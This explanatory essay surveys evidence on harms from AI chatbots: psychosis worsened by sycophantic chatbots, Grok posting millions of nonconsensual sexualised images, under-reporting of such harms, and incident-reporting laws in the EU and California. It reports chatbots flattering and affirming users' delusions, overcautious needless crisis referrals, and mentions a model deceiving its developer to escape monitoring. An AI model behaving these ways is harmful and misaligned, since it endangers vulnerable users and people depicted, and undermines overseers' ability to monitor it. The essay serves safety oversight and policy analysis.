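In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used a chatbot in neutral ways, and 28 had delusions about AI but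 no documented chatbot use.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, and 25 had already taken psychiatric medicines. Among the neutral users, 3 of 17 were in their first episode, as were 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI.

Clinics that treat early psychosis might therefore be good places to watch for harm from chatbots. But the groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61% runs from about 42% to 76%. Doctors may also search harder for a trigger in a first episode of psychosis than in a relapse of long-standing schizophrenia, which would make chatbots look more harmful in first episodes.

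Bergson and colleagues also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They mention that model's sycophancy but say their study design cannot establish causation. The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, and chatbots became much more popular and more familiar to doctors during that time, so some increase was likely whichever model people were using.

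The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, which Bergson and colleagues say "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The comparison means little because the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years, the second a share of users in one week, and the third a share of messages. They could be close or far apart whatever the true risk.

According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. Therapists with a striking case are more likely to answer a journalist, so these accounts add detail but no better basis for estimating how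 common such cases are.

### How much goes unreported

A doctor can record chatbot use only if someone mentions it. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those had told no one. Nationally, that is about 8.2 million young people who sought advice, of whom about 5.2 million told no one. The share seeking advice had been 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

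The survey measured use, not harm. Nearly 92% of the young people who sought advice rated it somewhat or very helpful, though RAND cautions that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery. Respondents who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice. Doctors are therefore already seeing many of the young people who use chatbots this way, but may have to ask them about it to find out.

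Cases can also disappear at later steps. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 young people, and 37% of them tell someone. If a doctor hears of half of those cases and records half of what they hear, and a search of the records finds 80% of the notes, then researchers will count

1,000 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 74

No step loses more than about two thirds of the cases, yet together they lose 93%.

Drug safety researchers have measured how many adverse reactions go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions that researchers found by intensive searching with those that had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from the official system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

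That range is too wide to provide a standard multiplier for chatbot reports. If 82% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 cases. At 94% they represent about 1,700, and at 98% they represent 5,000.

Serious harm often goes unreported too. In five of the general practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it stayed at 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of the 674 cases had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

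Deaths may be reported somewhat more completely. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital records. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130% of hospital episodes, and from 7 to 168% for fatal reactions. A figure above 100% means that the two sources did not count the same cases. With RotaShield, VAERS received reports of about half of all cases, but that was after heavy publicity about one vaccine and one easily recognised illness.

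Chatbot harm is probably harder to report than a drug reaction. A patient's chart lists their medicines but not the chatbots they use, and a delusion that a chatbot encouraged may look like any other. Patients can also leave out the most useful information, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, mentions cases in which patients disclosed that they used a chatbot but not what they had told it.

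Unequal reporting also distorts comparisons between user groups. If doctors hear about 20% of the adults a chatbot harms but only 5% of the teenagers, harm that is equally common in both groups will look four times as common in adults.

Clinics could estimate how many cases their notes miss by asking every patient the same questions, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. Suppose a clinic's notes mention harmful chatbot use in 10 of its 500 new patients a year. If asking every patient reveals 50 cases, the notes had a sensitivity of 20%. A few clinics doing this would form a sentinel network, and their results could help others interpret routine notes.

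To investigate whether chatbot conversations cause psychotic symptoms, researchers need to know which came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study in which teams from the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Dated messages could show whether a delusion was already present when the chatbot began to agree with it. Patients who share their logs may differ from those who refuse, so the study may be better at explaining how harm happens than at estimating how often it does.

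### The Grok images

A chatbot can harm people who never use it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The users had no reason to complain because they got what they wanted, and the women and children in the pictures did not appear in Grok's records as users. To find out who was being harmed, the provider would have had to classify the people in the images, because splitting failure rates by user group would not have shown this.

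Grok's image-editing feature appeared on 29 December, according to Newswav. Use rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X could have seen this fourteenfold rise in its own figures without identifying any victims. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement but did not mention the images.

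Outsiders noticed quickly because the images were public. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. Two larger counts followed on 22 January, one by the New York Times and the other by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
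|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from the first week of January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 11 days |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its staff checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help classify its sample. It then extrapolated to every image Grok had posted in the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures, which imply a total of about 4.62 million images:

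12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sampling error in this estimate is only about 30,000, but the choice of definition affects it far more. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and neither group could tell from an image whether the person in it had consented.

The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Extrapolation gives about 23,000 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could move the estimate outside that range. If the analysis had wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 sampled images as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes and the estimate would fall below 19,000.

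Such qualifications are easily lost. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and it counted sexualised images, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

The counts also covered only what Grok posted on X. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child abuse imagery, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Conger and colleagues report that the restrictions X introduced in January did not extend to the app or the website. If users moved to either one, the counts would fall even if the number of victims did not.

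Outside researchers also need access to collect samples. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, writes that X blocked his organisation's research into sexualized images. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 or 9 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that it would block users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The announcement came 16 days after the feature appeared and eight days before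 the two large estimates were published. Individual complaints, small early counts and government pressure all came before the best statistics.

Regulators opened cases quickly but took much longer to decide them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began its investigation about two weeks after the feature appeared. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law. One question was how easily users could report illegal content. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Grok's maker had meanwhile stopped people in the UK from generating pornography in the separate app.

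In the European Union, a ban on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent took effect in December 2026. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the European Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect people from such tools. Vergnolle argues that the EU's older Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess systemic risks, should already have helped to prevent the episode. She considers it an open question whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement.

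### What the law makes providers report

The ban prohibits a kind of product, but other laws require providers to report what goes wrong. The main European and Californian rules differ in what triggers a report:

| Rule | What a provider must report | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority in the country where the incident happened | December 2027 or August 2028 |
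| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents with the most capable models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | Underlying duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols on suicidal thoughts | Once a year from 1 July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention | January 2026 |
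| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | January 2026 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The person harmed does not have to be a user. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

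The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is at least reasonably likely. Such a link is easier to establish when a machine crushes a worker's hand than when a chatbot agrees with a delusion. Researchers who examined 38 suspicious Danish cases could not say what the chatbots had caused, and a provider could honestly reach the same conclusion about a single user.

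The code of practice covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. It gives companies a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's binding duty to track and report serious incidents. Companies that sign it agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and research as well as in their own logs. They must also tell users and other people how to report incidents. A company's initial report describes the harm and the victim or affected group, and the company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

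This rule is the most likely to capture harm to people who never used the product. It also comes closest to providing a breakdown by group, but only for the incidents that companies report. It does not require a count of conversations or users, so the AI Office cannot calculate an incident rate. The office receives reports from several companies and could look for patterns across them, but it does not have to publish the pooled data. National authorities must also pass reports under Article 73 to the Commission.

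California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The state will post the data from operators' annual reports online, without personal information.

The reported figure is the number of referrals, without the number of conversations that warranted one. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals. If 11,000 conversations warranted a referral at the first company and 40,000 at the second, the first missed 9% and the second missed 75%, but their reports would look the same. Needless referrals, like those ChatGPT gave to teenagers who asked about ADHD, would also raise the count. The law does not require figures by age or language. It will put several companies' counts in one place, but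 those counts would not include a user who died without receiving a referral.

SB 53 deals with much larger disasters. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one event. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

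SB 53 would ordinarily not cover a single suicide after months of conversation, or the Grok images. The Office of Emergency Services also takes reports from the public and will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. The summary will pool incidents across developers, but the law does not require it to include a denominator or a breakdown by user group.

### The case for shared reports

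None of these rules creates an AI equivalent of VAERS, where anyone can report a suspected harm and researchers can compare products. The strongest reason to build one is that a pattern may be too faint for any single company to see. Suppose five providers each expect one report a month of a chatbot telling someone with bipolar disorder to stop their medicine, and each receives three. A provider would receive three or more by chance in about 8% of months, so none of them would have much reason to worry. But together they have 15 reports when they expected 5, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one month in 4,000.

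Shared reporting would also help people who do not know which company to contact. A psychiatrist may know only that a patient talked to "an AI", and a woman in an altered photograph may not know which tool made it. With enough reports, investigators could apply disproportionality analysis, but they would still need usage figures from each provider to estimate incident rates. A workable system might therefore collect incident reports from the public and monthly conversation counts from providers, broken down by age band, language and type of product.

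Privacy is the most serious objection. A report that gives someone's age, town, diagnosis and last conversation could identify the patient even without a name. For this reason, Østergaard's group could not describe its 38 cases in detail and had to withhold the exact number in any category with fewer than five patients. A public database would need similar rules, which would hide the smallest groups, as Clio's minimum cluster size does. Authorised investigators could see more than the public, but someone who fears losing a job or custody of a child may not trust the investigators either.

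Ryan McBain, who led the RAND survey, argues in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI can publish aggregate results for its teen protections without exposing private conversations. He wants the company to disclose whether outcomes differ between groups and to let independent researchers verify them. These aggregates avoid much of the privacy problem, but they include only what the provider could measure, so they would not replace outside reports.

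The cost depends mostly on how thoroughly reports are checked. If 50,000 arrive in a year and each takes an hour to follow up, the system needs about 30 full-time staff. Requiring companies to report every conversation with signs of suicidal planning would produce far too many reports to check, since OpenAI's estimate implies more than a million such users a week. Limiting reports to cases involving a death, a hospital admission or an image of a child would keep the number manageable, but would miss milder harm that might have given an earlier warning. Small companies would also find the paperwork harder to afford than OpenAI would.

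Unverified reports can mislead people who treat them as findings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the Danish study as an incident. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides, the causal claim the Danish researchers had declined to make. Someone who counted the monitor's entries would also count a study of 38 patients as one event.

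News coverage has similar limits. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. The review advises caution about the stories' descriptions of dependence on chatbots, because they rest on media accounts rather than validated measures. If a shared database accepted such stories alongside hospital records without distinguishing them, one widely covered death could be mistaken for many.

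Like VAERS, an AI database could accept doubtful reports as long as investigators treated them only as leads. It could label each report as unverified, supported by a transcript or medical record, or confirmed by an independent reviewer, and could merge duplicates before anyone counts them. Investigators would also need the power to obtain the relevant logs from the provider, since a screenshot may leave out earlier messages.
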